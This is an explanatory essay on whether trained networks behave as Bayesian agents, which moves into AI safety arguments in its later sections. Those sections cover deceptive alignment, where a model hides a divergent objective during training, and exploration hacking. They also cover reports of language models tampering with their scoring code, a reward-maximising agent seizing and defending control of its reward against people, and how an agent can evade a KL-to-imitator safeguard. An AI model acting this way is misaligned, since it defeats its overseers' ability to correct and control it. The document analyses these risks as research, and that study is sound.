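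### Bayesian prediction and Bayesian selection

People who call neural networks Bayesian may be making either of two claims. One, which we call Bayesian prediction, is that the finished network's outputs within a context match the posterior-weighted average over tasks. The network that gives heads a probability of 0.841 after three heads is an example.

The other, Bayesian selection, is about the training run. It holds that a run ends at a given solution with the probability Bayes' rule would assign it, given a prior over weights and the training data. Suppose two solutions fit the training data equally well, and randomly drawn weights produce solution A nine times as often as solution B. Under Bayesian selection, about 90 per cent of training runs would end at A.

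Bayesian prediction and Bayesian selection of weights do not imply each other. A programmer can write the formula for a coin of unknown bias by hand, and the program will predict as a Bayesian without any selection of weights. Perfect Bayesian selection among networks that remember only the latest toss would, given enough data, find the best of them, but that network would still depart from the Bayesian prediction, giving heads a probability of 0.757 after three heads in a row.

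### Which prior the network ends up with

In the coin experiments, the hidden parameters were drawn anew for each episode. If a developer instead reuses a fixed set of tasks, the best predictor for the training distribution assigns zero probability to any task outside that set.

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) examined whether transformers become this narrow. Each prompt listed up to 16 noisy examples of a linear function with eight inputs, and the transformer had to predict the next output. Before training, the experimenters drew M functions from a normal distribution, and every training prompt used one of them. They call M the task diversity.

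Two exact Bayesian predictors served as comparisons for the transformer. The memorising predictor has a prior over only the M training functions and achieves the lowest possible training loss. Ridge regression has the original normal distribution over all linear functions as its prior, so it is the best predictor for new functions drawn from that distribution.

The two predictors can give very different estimates of a slope. Suppose training used only y = x and y = −x, with a noise variance of 0.25, and the prompt contains a single example, x = 1 and y = 0.4. The memorising predictor assigns y = x a posterior probability of 0.96, so it estimates the slope as 0.92. Ridge regression, with a prior variance of 1, estimates 0.4/1.25 = 0.32. If the true slope is 0.4, then as more examples are added, the ridge estimate approaches 0.4 and the memorising predictor's estimate approaches 1.

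With up to about 64 training functions, the transformer behaved like the memorising predictor and did badly on new functions. As the number of training functions increased, it moved towards ridge regression, which improved its results on new functions but left its training loss above the minimum.

If this happened only because training was too short, more training on the same functions should have brought the transformer closer to the memorising predictor. It did for up to 2^14 functions (16,384), but at 2^15 and above, more training brought the transformer closer to ridge regression. A standard run at 2^15 already included about 3,900 prompts for each function. A smaller transformer had a threshold between 2^11 and 2^12 functions, which did not change when Raventós and colleagues trained it four times as long.

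Raventós and colleagues call the behaviour above the threshold non-Bayesian. Ridge regression is Bayesian too, but its prior is the distribution that produced the training functions rather than the functions themselves. The result therefore counts against the narrower claim that the network becomes Bayes-optimal for the functions it trained on. Anyone who used those functions as the prior would have wrongly predicted that a network above the threshold would fail on new ones.

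The threshold also depends on details that the optimal-agent model leaves out. A stronger penalty on large weights lowered it, and adding layers to the small transformer raised it. The threshold was about 2^14, 2^15 and 2^16 functions with 8, 16 and 32 inputs, so it grew roughly in proportion to the number of inputs. The space of possible functions grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the transformer was not simply covering that space with memorised examples.

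### Abilities that appear and then fade

A network can also change strategy during training while its loss falls steadily. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) gave transformers eight labelled images of handwritten characters and trained them to label a ninth. Three of the eight always showed the same character as the ninth, so a network could copy the label from the context. It could also memorise the labels, because each of the 1,600 characters kept the same label throughout training.

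The experimenters tested for copying by giving two characters the labels 0 and 1 at random in each test prompt, so memorised labels were useless and guessing would be right half the time. They tested for memorisation by removing the matching character from the context.

Accuracy on the relabelled characters rose and then declined over tens of millions of training steps, while memorisation slowly improved and the training loss kept falling. An earlier study with the same settings stopped after 500,000 steps, before accuracy peaked, so it did not show the decline. A developer who monitored only the training loss would also have missed it.

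The relabelled characters never occur in the training distribution, so the decline doesn't contradict the proof about log-loss. Singh and colleagues suggest that memorising eventually replaces copying because attention picks out the matching example imperfectly, so copying always has a slightly higher loss.

The decline was slower when there were more characters, and when a few were common and many rare, as with words in ordinary text. Making the networks deeper had no consistent effect. A moderate penalty on large weights seemed to stop the decline for as long as the experimenters trained, but a stronger penalty brought it back. Singh and colleagues did not test large language models. They suggest that the statistics of language may explain why nobody had reported the decline in such models, and warn that much longer training might still produce it.

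Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, found a similar sequence in the regression task. They trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million weights on sets of 1 to 32,768 functions and on an unlimited supply. Their thresholds differ from those of Raventós and colleagues, who used other architectures and training settings.

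| Training functions | Course of training |
|---|---|
| A handful | Straight to the memorising predictor |
| 16 to 128 | Towards ridge regression, then to the memorising predictor |
| 182 and 256 | Ends between the two |
| 362 or more | To ridge regression, where it stays |

A developer who stopped a training run on 64 functions early could get a network that handles new functions fairly well. With more training, the same network would reach a lower training loss but handle new functions badly. The Bayes-optimal predictor for the training distribution is the same at both points, and it describes only the later network.

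### Predicting when the strategy changes

Training passes through a generalising solution before it ends with a memorising one that has a lower loss. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains this as a trade-off between loss and complexity. The memorising predictor is more complex because it has to store every training task, while the generalising predictor needs only a rule that works for all of them. If training favours simple solutions at first, the network will generalise until the lower loss of memorising outweighs its added complexity.

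They turned this into a formula for the network's outputs. At any point in training, the predicted output is p × (memorising prediction) + (1 − p) × (generalising prediction), where

ln(p/(1 − p)) = γ × N^(1−α) × ΔL − ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β).

Here N is the amount of training and ΔL is the extra loss of the generalising predictor on the training tasks. K_M and K_G are the complexities of the memorising and generalising predictors. Nobody can calculate a program's complexity exactly, so Wurgaft and colleagues compressed each predictor's code and stored data with several standard compressors and took the smallest result as the estimate. They fitted α, β and γ to the outputs of trained transformers.

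The predictors have equal weight when the two terms on the right cancel. Solving for N gives a switching time proportional to (complexity gap / ΔL)^(1/(1−α)). If α is 0.5, the exponent is 2. If adding tasks then doubles the complexity gap and halves ΔL, the switch takes 16 times as much training. With enough tasks, the switch might take more training than anyone would run.

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on linear regression, on a classification task, and on sequences of coloured balls from a limited set of urns. In each setting, they fitted the three parameters to some of the checkpoints from 11 training runs and predicted the rest. They repeated this with different network widths, context lengths and numbers of dimensions. On average, the formula accounted for 97 per cent of the variation in the regression outputs and agreed with 92 per cent of the classifications. For the urns,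 the rank correlation was 0.97.

These are strong results for a formula with three parameters, and the formula could have failed, unlike a prior that someone adjusts after each wrong prediction. But the experimenters knew both candidate strategies in advance, and nobody has a list of candidates for a large language model. They also fitted the formula only to sequences of the kind used in training.

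The formula also shows why Bayesian selection does not imply Bayesian prediction. Its weight p depends on how much training the network has had, but not on the prompt. Suppose p is 0.5 and a prompt is nine times as likely under the generalising predictor's assumptions as under the memorising predictor's. A Bayesian unsure which assumptions applied would reduce the weight on memorising to 0.1 for the rest of that prompt, but the formula keeps it at 0.5. A network that fits the formula in the middle of training therefore averages two Bayesian predictors in a way that no Bayesian would, even though the average comes from a Bayesian account of training.

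Wurgaft and colleagues argue that the useful question is under what assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian. On their account, the generalising network is a rational choice for a learner that prefers simple solutions and has seen limited data. This is a claim about the whole training process, and it doesn't imply that the network is Bayes-optimal for its training distribution.

### Does gradient descent sample from a posterior?

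Wurgaft and colleagues apply Bayes' rule to two strategies. We can also apply it to the weights themselves and ask whether gradient descent finds each solution as often as its posterior probability predicts. In 2021, Mingard and colleagues tested this on small classification problems. They estimated how often stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of training networks, reached a particular set of answers on the test data, and compared this with how often randomly drawn weights that fitted the training data would give the same answers.

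The two probabilities agreed well across several orders of magnitude, plausibly because some solutions occupy far more of the space of possible weights than others, so both a random draw and a training run are more likely to reach them. The agreement was not exact, and the remaining differences depended on the training settings.

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, describes how the posterior over weights changes as data accumulate. For a solution with average loss L, the theory assigns a quantity called the free energy, which after n samples is approximately

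F = n × L + λ × ln n.

The posterior probability of the region around a solution is proportional to exp(−F), where F is the free energy, so the region with the lowest free energy is the most probable. The local learning coefficient, λ, measures how precisely the weights must be set to keep the loss near its minimum.

To see what λ measures, suppose a network has one weight, w, and its lowest loss is at w = 0. If the loss is w² above its minimum, the weights with loss within 0.0001 of the minimum span a range of 0.02. If the loss is w⁴ above its minimum, they span 0.2. In general, the volume of weights with loss within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as ε^λ, so λ is 1/2 in the first case and 1/4 in the second. With n samples, only weights with loss within about 1/n of the minimum matter. Their volume is about n^(−λ), and its negative logarithm, λ log n, is the second term of the free energy.

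Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.31 and λ = 10, and a complex one has a loss of 0.30 and λ = 60.

| Samples | Free energy, simple | Free energy, complex | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3,192 | 3,553 | Simple |
| 54,500 | 17,004 | 17,004 | About equal |
| 100,000 | 31,115 | 30,691 | Complex |

The posterior starts to favour the complex solution when 0.01n = 50 ln n, at about 54,500 samples. Near that point, it takes only about 650 more samples to raise that solution's posterior probability from 5 to 95 per cent. The losses of the two solutions stay the same throughout, but the difference of 0.01 between them counts for more as n grows.

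Carroll and colleagues used this trade-off to explain their regression results. With few functions, memorising has both lower loss and lower complexity, so training should go straight to it. With more functions, memorising becomes more complex and its advantage in loss shrinks, so ridge regression should come first. They estimated λ from the average rise in loss at weights near those of the trained network. As expected, λ for the memorising networks increased with the number of functions, and it passed the value for ridge regression at about the number where the temporary phase began to appear.

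However, λ unexpectedly stopped rising once there were more than 32 functions. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the trained networks may only partly implement the memorising predictor. They could not measure λ for the ideal predictors, because it depends on the architecture that implements them. Their evidence supports the direction of the trade-off, but they can't use it to calculate when the switch will happen.

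### Where gradient descent departs from the posterior

As long as memorising has even a slightly lower loss, the posterior must eventually favour it, because n grows faster than ln n. But in Carroll and colleagues' experiments, transformers trained on 362 or more functions never moved from ridge regression to memorising. Carroll and colleagues don't settle on an explanation, but list limited capacity, insufficient training, a loss of the ability to keep learning, and a real difference between gradient descent and Bayesian selection as possible reasons.

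Wurgaft and colleagues dispute that the change stops, because in their urn experiments even networks trained on many tasks kept drifting slowly towards memorising. The threshold that Raventós and colleagues found would then depend partly on when they stopped training. Their results from extending the small transformer's training fourfold are evidence against this, but not strong evidence if the switching time grows as steeply as the formula implies.

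The rate of learning also differs. In the free energy, a thousand samples count the same whether they come early or late. In Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, evidence grows with the amount of training, N, as N^(1−α), so with α = 0.5, a hundred times as much training gives only ten times as much evidence. Training also depends on the learning rate, the size of each weight change, which has no counterpart in a posterior. Wurgaft and colleagues found that gradually reducing it made the networks follow the predicted path more closely at first, but later seemed to slow the move to memorising.

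*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) studied networks trained on a task they could solve from the context or from memory. The networks developed in-context learning during training, then replaced it with a hybrid strategy that relied on stored labels but restricted them by what was in the context. The paper presents evidence that strategies can help one another develop even while they compete, which may explain how in-context learning emerges. To forecast the order in which strategies develop, we would need to know which parts of the network they share, as well as their losses and complexities.

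In grokking, training runs in the opposite direction. A network first memorises its training examples and much later finds a simpler solution that also works on new ones. If both solutions have the same training loss, the free energy formula favours the simpler one at every sample size, so it can't explain why the network memorised first. Carroll and colleagues note that the formula omits smaller terms that could allow for the transition. A more ordinary explanation is that gradient descent changes the weights in small steps, so it may reach a nearby complex solution long before a distant simple one.

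Some evidence does suggest that training broadly resembles Bayesian inference. According to *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, Bornschein and colleagues found that networks' losses on successive data fell much as the theory of Bayesian mixtures predicts, with simple structure learned early and more complex structure later. This fits Carroll's and Wurgaft's results. It suggests that loss and complexity are useful guides to training, but not that a training run draws its weights from an exact posterior.

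Any forecast of this kind also depends on how we measure complexity. Wurgaft and colleagues used the size of a compressed program, whereas λ depends on how the loss changes around particular weights. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician and one of Carroll's co-authors, warns that the link between short descriptions and low free energy holds for "regular" statistical models. In these models, different parameter values give different predictions, and every small change in the parameters has a measurable effect. Neural networks are not regular, and Murfet expects their biases to be more complex than a preference for short descriptions, though he says he doesn't know what they are. An argument therefore needs further support if it claims that training will produce a certain kind of agent because that agent has a short description.

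### Equal scores in training, different goals in use

These biases matter most when several solutions have the same training score but behave differently on inputs that don't occur in training. In one experiment from 2022, Langosco and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an agent to reach a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the far right of the level during training. When they moved it elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. It still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, so it had kept its skills but used them for the wrong goal. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

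"Reach the coin" and "reach the end" earn the same reward in every training level. Both are Bayes-optimal for the training distribution, so the optimal-agent model doesn't predict which one training will produce. If a few training levels had the coin elsewhere, only reaching the coin would be optimal. But if the coin is elsewhere in just one level in a thousand, an agent that always runs to the end still earns 99.9 per cent of the available reward. Whether training removes such a small shortfall depends on the training dynamics.

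Perfect Bayesian selection would not solve this problem either, because a training run produces one network and no record of the alternatives. If the posterior probability were 0.7 for the coin-seeking solution and 0.3 for the end-seeking one, a system that kept both solutions could detect that they disagreed when the coin moved, and could ask for help. Training several networks and comparing them would help only if the runs ended differently. If each run has a 99 per cent chance of reaching the same solution, ten independent runs have about a 90 per cent chance of all reaching it, even though another solution fits the data equally well.

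In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues raised the more worrying possibility that training might produce a network that is itself an optimiser. Such a network would compare possible actions internally and choose the ones that best served some objective. They call such a network a mesa-optimiser and its objective a mesa-objective, to distinguish that objective from the one the developer used in training. For example, the agent in the coin game might contain a planner that searches for the shortest route to the end of the level.

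*Risks from Learned Optimization* argues that training may favour networks that search for ways to achieve an internal objective, because one general search procedure can replace a long list of responses to different situations. The internal objective need only produce good scores in training. In the case the paper calls deceptive alignment, the network's objective differs from the one it is trained on, but it behaves well in training because it expects that this will prevent developers from changing its objective. It would act differently once it judged that training was over.

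This argument concerns what training could produce, and the optimal-agent model can't establish how likely that outcome is. A table of responses, a planner with the intended objective and a deceptive planner may all give the same outputs on every training input. If deployment inputs came from the same distribution as training inputs, the network couldn't distinguish deployment from training, and its average performance would carry over. But deployed systems receive inputs involving new dates, events and tools, and a network may be able to tell from these that training has ended. The central question is then how likely training is to produce each kind of network, and Murfet's objection applies to estimates based on description length.

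The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) treats this as an open research problem. In *Learning Theory*, part of its research agenda, AISI asks whether a few measurable quantities, such as the training loss and λ, could describe a training run well enough to predict where it will end. AISI observes that runs with the same architecture can end at qualitatively different solutions, and asks which conditions, such as the initial weights, the learning-rate schedule or the order of the data, determine the solution a run reaches. It also asks whether developers could detect an approaching change early enough to intervene.

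AISI asks whether training has distinct phases, some with mesa-objectives (the objectives of learned optimisers) and some without, and whether researchers could reconstruct a mesa-objective from saved checkpoints, gradients and training data. Reconstruction would require developers to keep the right records during training. The finished network's behaviour on ordinary inputs might not reveal the objective.

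AISI notes that reinforcement learning makes forecasts harder because the data change as the policy improves. A gambler that tries arm B more often collects more evidence about it, and that evidence affects the next change to the gambler's weights. The free energy formula assumes that samples come from a fixed distribution, so it doesn't cover this case without modification.

### When the system goes on learning

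A network that is exactly Bayes-optimal at release may not stay so under online learning, because its later responses also depend on the data it receives after release and on the rule that updates its weights.

If we count the weights as part of the system's memory, the whole system, including its update rule, is one fixed function from histories to actions, as AIXI is. But memory-based meta-learning trains only the network's use of its context. The developer chooses the rule for updating the weights, usually some form of gradient descent, and the original training does not test how well that rule works over the system's lifetime. To call the whole system Bayes-optimal, we would need evidence that the weight updates are also approximately Bayesian and that they lead to good actions.

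Online learning can still be an advantage. On a coin that lands heads one time in ten, the frozen predictor for the fair and bent coins lost about 0.53 bits per toss. Suppose an online predictor starts at 0.5 and, after each toss, moves its probability 5 per cent of the way towards 1 for heads or 0 for tails. After 50 tosses, its average prediction is about 0.13. In the long run, it keeps fluctuating around 0.1 by about five percentage points because it gives recent tosses too much weight, but it loses only about 0.02 bits per toss as a result. It does much better than the frozen Bayesian predictor because it isn't restricted to the two training coins.

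An agent's updates can also make it worse. Suppose the gambler starts with the Bayes-optimal policy of trying B first, and reduces its probability of trying B after every casino where B pays nothing. The chance that B pays nothing in all of the first three casinos is 0.6³, or about 22 per cent. If the updates are large enough that the gambler then stops trying B, its data will contain only pulls of A, so nothing will correct the mistake. If its weights had been frozen, it would have tried B again in the fourth casino.

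According to *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, a language model adapting to a prompt uses its existing prior, whereas fine-tuning changes the prior and may fit it too closely to a narrow set of tasks. The paper cites Lampinen and colleagues, who found that language models often generalise more broadly from information in the context than from the same information learned through fine-tuning. A document can therefore affect a model differently depending on whether a user puts it in the prompt or a developer trains the model on it.

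Continued training may also remove behaviour the developer wanted to keep. Given the decline that Singh and colleagues found, a system whose loss keeps falling in deployment could still become less adaptable than it was at release. AISI asks how quickly models forget safety constraints during continual fine-tuning, and whether anyone can prove an upper limit on the rate. It also points out that online training can reduce the mismatch between training and deployment, but that the available guarantees apply to average regret. A system could satisfy such a guarantee and still make a single disastrous error.

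A developer can avoid some of these problems by freezing each version, testing it, and training the next version separately on data from the previous one. Each version is then a fixed policy, which the optimal-agent model may describe well. But that model doesn't describe the change from one version to the next, because the developer and the training procedure produce it. Tests of the old version also may not reveal what the new one has lost.

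## Conclusions about AI systems drawn from the optimal-agent model

Researchers who model AI systems as optimal agents mostly want to draw conclusions about systems that don't exist yet. Two such conclusions are that an agent trained on reward would take control of the reward, and that keeping an agent close to an imitator of human behaviour would not reliably restrain it. Both arguments are about exactly optimal agents, but training produces approximately optimal ones at best.

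### Modelling an advanced system and building one

In *Modeling versus Implementation*, Cole Wyeth distinguishes two uses for a theory of agents. He says some researchers, including Kosoy, hope to develop their theory until someone can translate it into code. Wyeth wants an abstract model of superintelligent agents that he can use to draw conclusions about safety, even if nobody ever builds anything like it. An earlier article, *Using theoretical models to plan for AI safety*, used AIXI-like agents in a similar way and called the approach exploratory engineering.

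Wyeth chooses AIXI for several reasons. It is uncertain about the world but has no computational limits, which he considers roughly right for an agent much smarter than anything it has to deal with. Because the model assumes unlimited intelligence, its conclusions still apply as real systems become more capable. The mathematics also makes the assumptions explicit, including that AIXI plans to maximise its total discounted reward. Wyeth notes that standard reinforcement learning instead trains a system on reward and then runs the behaviour it has learned.

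He is comfortable using such models to predict why a safety plan will fail. He concedes that showing a plan will work is harder, because the model must then remain accurate through vast increases in intelligence. A superintelligent system optimises so strongly that giving it almost the right goal may not be enough.

This asymmetry is reasonable because a single counterexample refutes a general claim. For example, the gambler at the one-way door never explores, which refutes the claim that a more patient agent will always explore. But a plan that fails in the model might still work for actual systems if they lack the property that makes it fail there, such as AIXI's exhaustive planning.

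One reply under Wyeth's post treats the distinction as a scale.

| Level | What the theorem describes | How the actual system is related to it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The exact algorithm in use | Identical, so developers could even verify the code formally |
| 2 | An algorithm that is feasible in theory but impractical | Very close in concept, with good arguments that the differences don't affect safety |
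| 3 | An idealised algorithm that inspired the system | Heuristics do much of the work, with some reason to hope that they don't affect safety |
| 4 | Something like AIXI | Little direct resemblance, but some reason to expect similar properties |

The reply then divides the scale into three questions: how strong the arguments are that the theorem's subject resembles the actual code, how good the evidence for the theorem is (it might be a full proof or only repeated failures to disprove it), and how far anyone can justify or test the assumptions.

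The optimal-agent model is well supported for the coin predictors because the proof is complete, and the experimenters generated the tasks themselves and measured the gap between the networks and the exact algorithm. For a large language model, the Gibbs inequality is just as certain, but it is much harder to test whether the training text can be described as a mixture over tasks. The support for AIXI consists almost entirely of proofs about its behaviour.

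The reply recommends staying as close to the first level as possible for safety. Models at the fourth level are still useful for demonstrating threats, comparing research programmes and as a backup plan. Another commenter agrees with the scale but thinks it is unrealistic to expect better than the third or fourth level.

One of the reply's suggestions is to include an unproven component, such as a neural network, in a system whose safety proof doesn't depend on it. In the casino, a controller could pull arm A unless the network supplied a proof that B pays and the controller verified it. The gambler would then earn at least 0.5 per pull, however bad the network was.

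### Would a reward-maximising agent take control of its reward?

In *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that when an agent has to learn its goal from its rewards, the data will be ambiguous.

Suppose a robot tidies a warehouse. Each evening, a supervisor enters 1 on a computer if the shelves are tidy and 0 if they aren't, and the robot receives this number as its reward. The robot's experience fits the hypothesis that tidy shelves produce reward as well as it fits the hypothesis that the number on the computer does. Cohen and colleagues point out that no observation can refute the hypothesis that the sending of the reward is what counts. If the robot tests this by leaving the shelves untidy one day and entering a 1 itself, it will receive a reward of 1, because the number on the computer is the reward.

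Whether the test is worthwhile depends on the same kind of calculation as trying arm B. Say that the robot gives the computer hypothesis a probability of 0.1 and has n days left. If the hypothesis is right, tampering earns 1 every day. If it is wrong, the robot loses one day's reward and goes back to tidying. The expected total is

0.1 × n + 0.9 × 0.8 × (n − 1) = 0.82n − 0.72,

compared with 0.8n for tidying every day. With more than 36 days left, the robot should test.

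Once it controls the number, the robot has a reason to protect that control. If there is a 0.1 per cent chance each day that someone restores the old arrangement, the robot can expect about 1,000 days of full reward, and halving the risk doubles this. Further protection always helps a little but takes resources. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, the paper concludes that a sufficiently advanced agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy, leaving none for growing food. In a popular account, The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, Cohen and Hutter write that deploying such an agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

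The argument depends on several premises:

- The trained system plans, choosing its actions by their expected effect on future reward.
- It takes the computer hypothesis seriously enough to test it.
- The test costs little compared with the possible gain.
- The system's available actions include some way to control the reward.
- The system can overcome people who try to stop it.

The premise about testing could be false under some priors. A robot with a dogmatic prior, convinced that touching the computer leads to zero reward forever, would never touch it and so never learn otherwise. Testing can also be too risky. If the first attempt carries a 3 per cent chance that the supervisor notices and switches the robot off for good, tampering yields less reward on average than tidying, however many days remain.

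The argument therefore holds only if the agent is capable enough to avoid being caught. *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?*, Towards AI's summary of the paper, states this premise more generally, saying that a sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a suboptimal one in any winnable game. It adds that a system limited to a few actions might have no way to intervene, but that internet access could give it many ways.

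The premise about planning relies on the claim that training converges to an optimal agent. AIXI plans for reward by definition, but a trained network might not. An earlier version of the argument, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), argues that because people can easily see how tampering would increase reward, a future system "designed to maximize reward" could see it too. This is persuasive for a system that does maximise reward, but it doesn't show that training produces such a system.

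### Turner's objection

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, disputes the premise about planning in his 2022 essay "Reward is not the optimization target". His argument starts from how reward changes a network. In the simplest policy-gradient method, a common kind of reinforcement learning, the update after an action a is

change in weights = η × r × ∇ log π(a | h).

Here r is the reward, h is the history and η sets the size of the step. The gradient, ∇ log π(a | h), is the direction to move the weights to increase the probability of action a. The update multiplies this gradient by r, but the network need not receive r as an input or represent it.

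A robot that receives a reward of 1 after tidying becomes more likely to tidy. If it never touches the computer that sends the reward during training, no update reinforces touching it. Training might leave the robot with the goal of tidy shelves, or with tidying habits and no goal, and neither gives it a reason to tamper with the computer.

In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen discussed whether reward is the optimisation target and how reinforcement learning compares with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, yet many people use contraception. The comparison shows that an optimisation process can produce agents with goals other than the one it selected for, but not how often this happens in neural networks.

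Turner's objection concerns what happens during training, while the argument for reward control concerns the optimal policy, so both can be right. If the robot touches the computer during training and receives a 1, the same update makes tampering more likely, and the policy with the highest average reward tampers whenever it can do so safely. The objection is also weaker for systems that plan with a learned model of reward, because predicted reward directly determines their choices. A language model is an intermediate case, because its training data may describe how reward-based training works, so it could reason about reward without first discovering it by accident.

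A comment under *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* claims that for any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm, average regret must vanish in the limit under some natural prior, and that deep reinforcement learning meets this standard even though nobody can yet describe the prior or the rate of convergence. Even if this is true, goal misgeneralisation remains a problem. We can't infer from the claim whether the robot will tamper with the computer, because a robot that wants tidy shelves and one that wants a high number both have zero regret under a prior in which the computer is always out of reach.

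Convergence may also depend on how the system behaves during training. The alignment team at UK AISI lists "exploration hacking" among its open problems. In exploration hacking, a model avoids trying certain actions, so training never reinforces them.

Some trained systems pursue their score at the expense of the task. In 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that recent language models sometimes tampered with the code that scored them instead of solving the problem, and similar reports followed in 2026. The tampering could be a habit, formed when training reinforced tampering that first occurred by chance, or the model could be working out what will earn reward. Experimenters could test between these explanations by telling a model that scoring now works in an unfamiliar way and checking whether its behaviour follows the new score. Even if it did, this would show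 only that the model pursues its score on one task, not that it plans to control its reward permanently.

Whether a nearly optimal robot must tamper depends on how often it has the opportunity in training. If it can reach the computer safely in half of its training episodes, a robot that never tampers earns 0.8 per day, against an optimum of 0.9, so any robot within 5 per cent of the optimum must tamper at least some of the time. If it can reach the computer in only one episode in 1,000, never tampering lowers its average score by 0.0002 per day, or 0.025 per cent of the optimum, so a robot with a very good training score might or might not tamper. The argument therefore applies to a nearly optimal robot only if the robot is also nearly optimal in the situations where it can tamper, and a good average score doesn't establish that.

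### Keeping an agent close to a human imitator

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne discuss imitation learning as one safeguard. The penalty that keeps a language model close to its pretrained predictor during reinforcement learning is a partial version of this. It is meant to let the agent improve on human behaviour without doing anything a trustworthy person would never do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024) that the penalty is unreliable when the predictor is Bayesian.

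Developers limit KL(agent ‖ imitator), which is large if the agent often takes actions that have very low probability under the imitator. This would be a strong safeguard if the imitator were a perfect copy of a trusted person, because any action the person never takes would have zero probability, and the divergence would be infinite for any agent that sometimes took it.

Training an imitator, however, reduces KL(person ‖ imitator), which is a different quantity. Suppose the person never presses a certain button, but the imitator assigns a probability of 0.01 to pressing it. The imitator's excess log-loss is only about 0.014 bits. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it, yet presses the button one time in a hundred.

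An agent that earns reward by pressing the button can press it many times with no more divergence from the imitator than a single press would add. Suppose an alarm sounds for the first time ever, and the imitator assigns probability 0.999 to the hypothesis that the person would never press the button and 0.001 to the hypothesis that the person would press it at every step. The agent's first press adds log₂(1,000), or about 10 bits, of divergence. It also rules out the first hypothesis, so the imitator now predicts pressing with certainty, and later presses add no divergence. The agent can therefore press the button 1,000 times with a total divergence of about 10 bits, an average of 0.01 bits per press.

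The imitator treats the agent's choice as evidence about the person, which is the same error as in the example of the prize and the frog. If it did not update on the agent's actions, every press would incur a penalty of 10 bits.

The theorem that Cohen and colleagues prove applies to an imitator that uses Solomonoff induction. Take any program in its prior that predicts people's actions. Another program in the prior behaves identically until some event E occurs, then searches for a policy with an expected utility above a target v and follows that policy. The additional code has a length of

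Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) + d bits,

where K is the length of the shortest program that describes or computes something. U is the agent's utility function, such as the sum of its rewards. The search also needs the number vξ, which is the target v multiplied by the imitator's probability for the history so far. The constant d covers the code for the search itself.

The longer program's prior weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's. Until E occurs, both programs make the same predictions, so the data cannot change this ratio. When E occurs, the imitator therefore gives any sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the high-utility policy gives it. That policy's divergence from the imitator is thus at most about Δ bits, no matter how long the agent acts.

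To exclude such policies, a developer would have to keep the agent's total lifetime divergence below Δ. More training data barely helps. It increases K(E) because it leaves fewer simple events that have never occurred, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. For example, the first day of 2050 has not happened yet and takes very few bits to describe.

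The theorem shows only that a policy with nearly maximal utility exists within the limit. The paper needs the further premise that such a policy is dangerous, which it supports partly with the argument about reward control. The agent must also be clever enough to find the policy.

Cohen and colleagues show that limiting total variation distance would be worse than limiting KL divergence, which they don't consider the source of the problem. Total variation distance measures how much probability the agent shifts from some outcomes to others. An agent allowed to shift 1 per cent could put all of it on the plan with the highest expected reward, even if the imitator were a perfect copy of a person who would never follow that plan.

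### A teacher that learned to say nothing

The same paper tests part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text. An agent plays a teacher and Mixtral plays the student in conversations of 256 tokens (words or parts of words). After each of the student's replies, a separate sentiment model scores how positive the reply is from 0 to 1, and the agent receives that score as its reward. Mixtral also serves as the imitator, and the experimenters limit the agent's total divergence from it to 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

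The agents learned to say nothing because a student tends to stay silent when the teacher does, an empty reply counts as neutral and earns a reward of 0.5, and short turns fit more rewards into a conversation. The agents used most of their divergence limit on the first few turns. After that, silence was the likely continuation, so it added little divergence. With a limit of 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more replies.

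In longer conversations under the same total limit, the agents were silent at least as often, although their average divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should track the total divergence. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts, it rated the original model's teaching above the 20-nat agent's in 89 per cent of comparisons and above the 10-nat agent's in 85 per cent.

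If an imitator shows a behaviour in one conversation in 22,000, an agent that always shows it has a KL divergence of 10 nats from the imitator. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one real teacher in 22,000 would respond to a student with repeated silence, so they infer that the imitator makes simple but inhuman behaviour too likely. This inference rests on a judgement about the training data, not a measurement of it. Web text includes worksheets and templates with blank lines after a speaker's name, so silence may be more common in the data than in classrooms.

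The results support the claim that an agent can switch to a simple behaviour by diverging once from the text predictor, then continue it with little further divergence. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't test whether reward-maximising plans are simple because they maximise reward. Silence is easy for a text predictor to continue, regardless of how much reward it earns. The experiment also involved only a few runs, and the experimenters discarded one of the four 10-nat agents because it hadn't learned to earn much reward.

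### What remains of the argument for an approximate imitator

The theorem concerns events that have never occurred, and the proof about log-loss places no constraint on a trained network for such events. An exact Bayesian imitator has to give the high-utility continuation a probability of at least 2^(−Δ). A network that is nearly Bayesian on average could give it far less, in which case the divergence limit would work better than the theorem suggests, or far more, in which case it would work worse.

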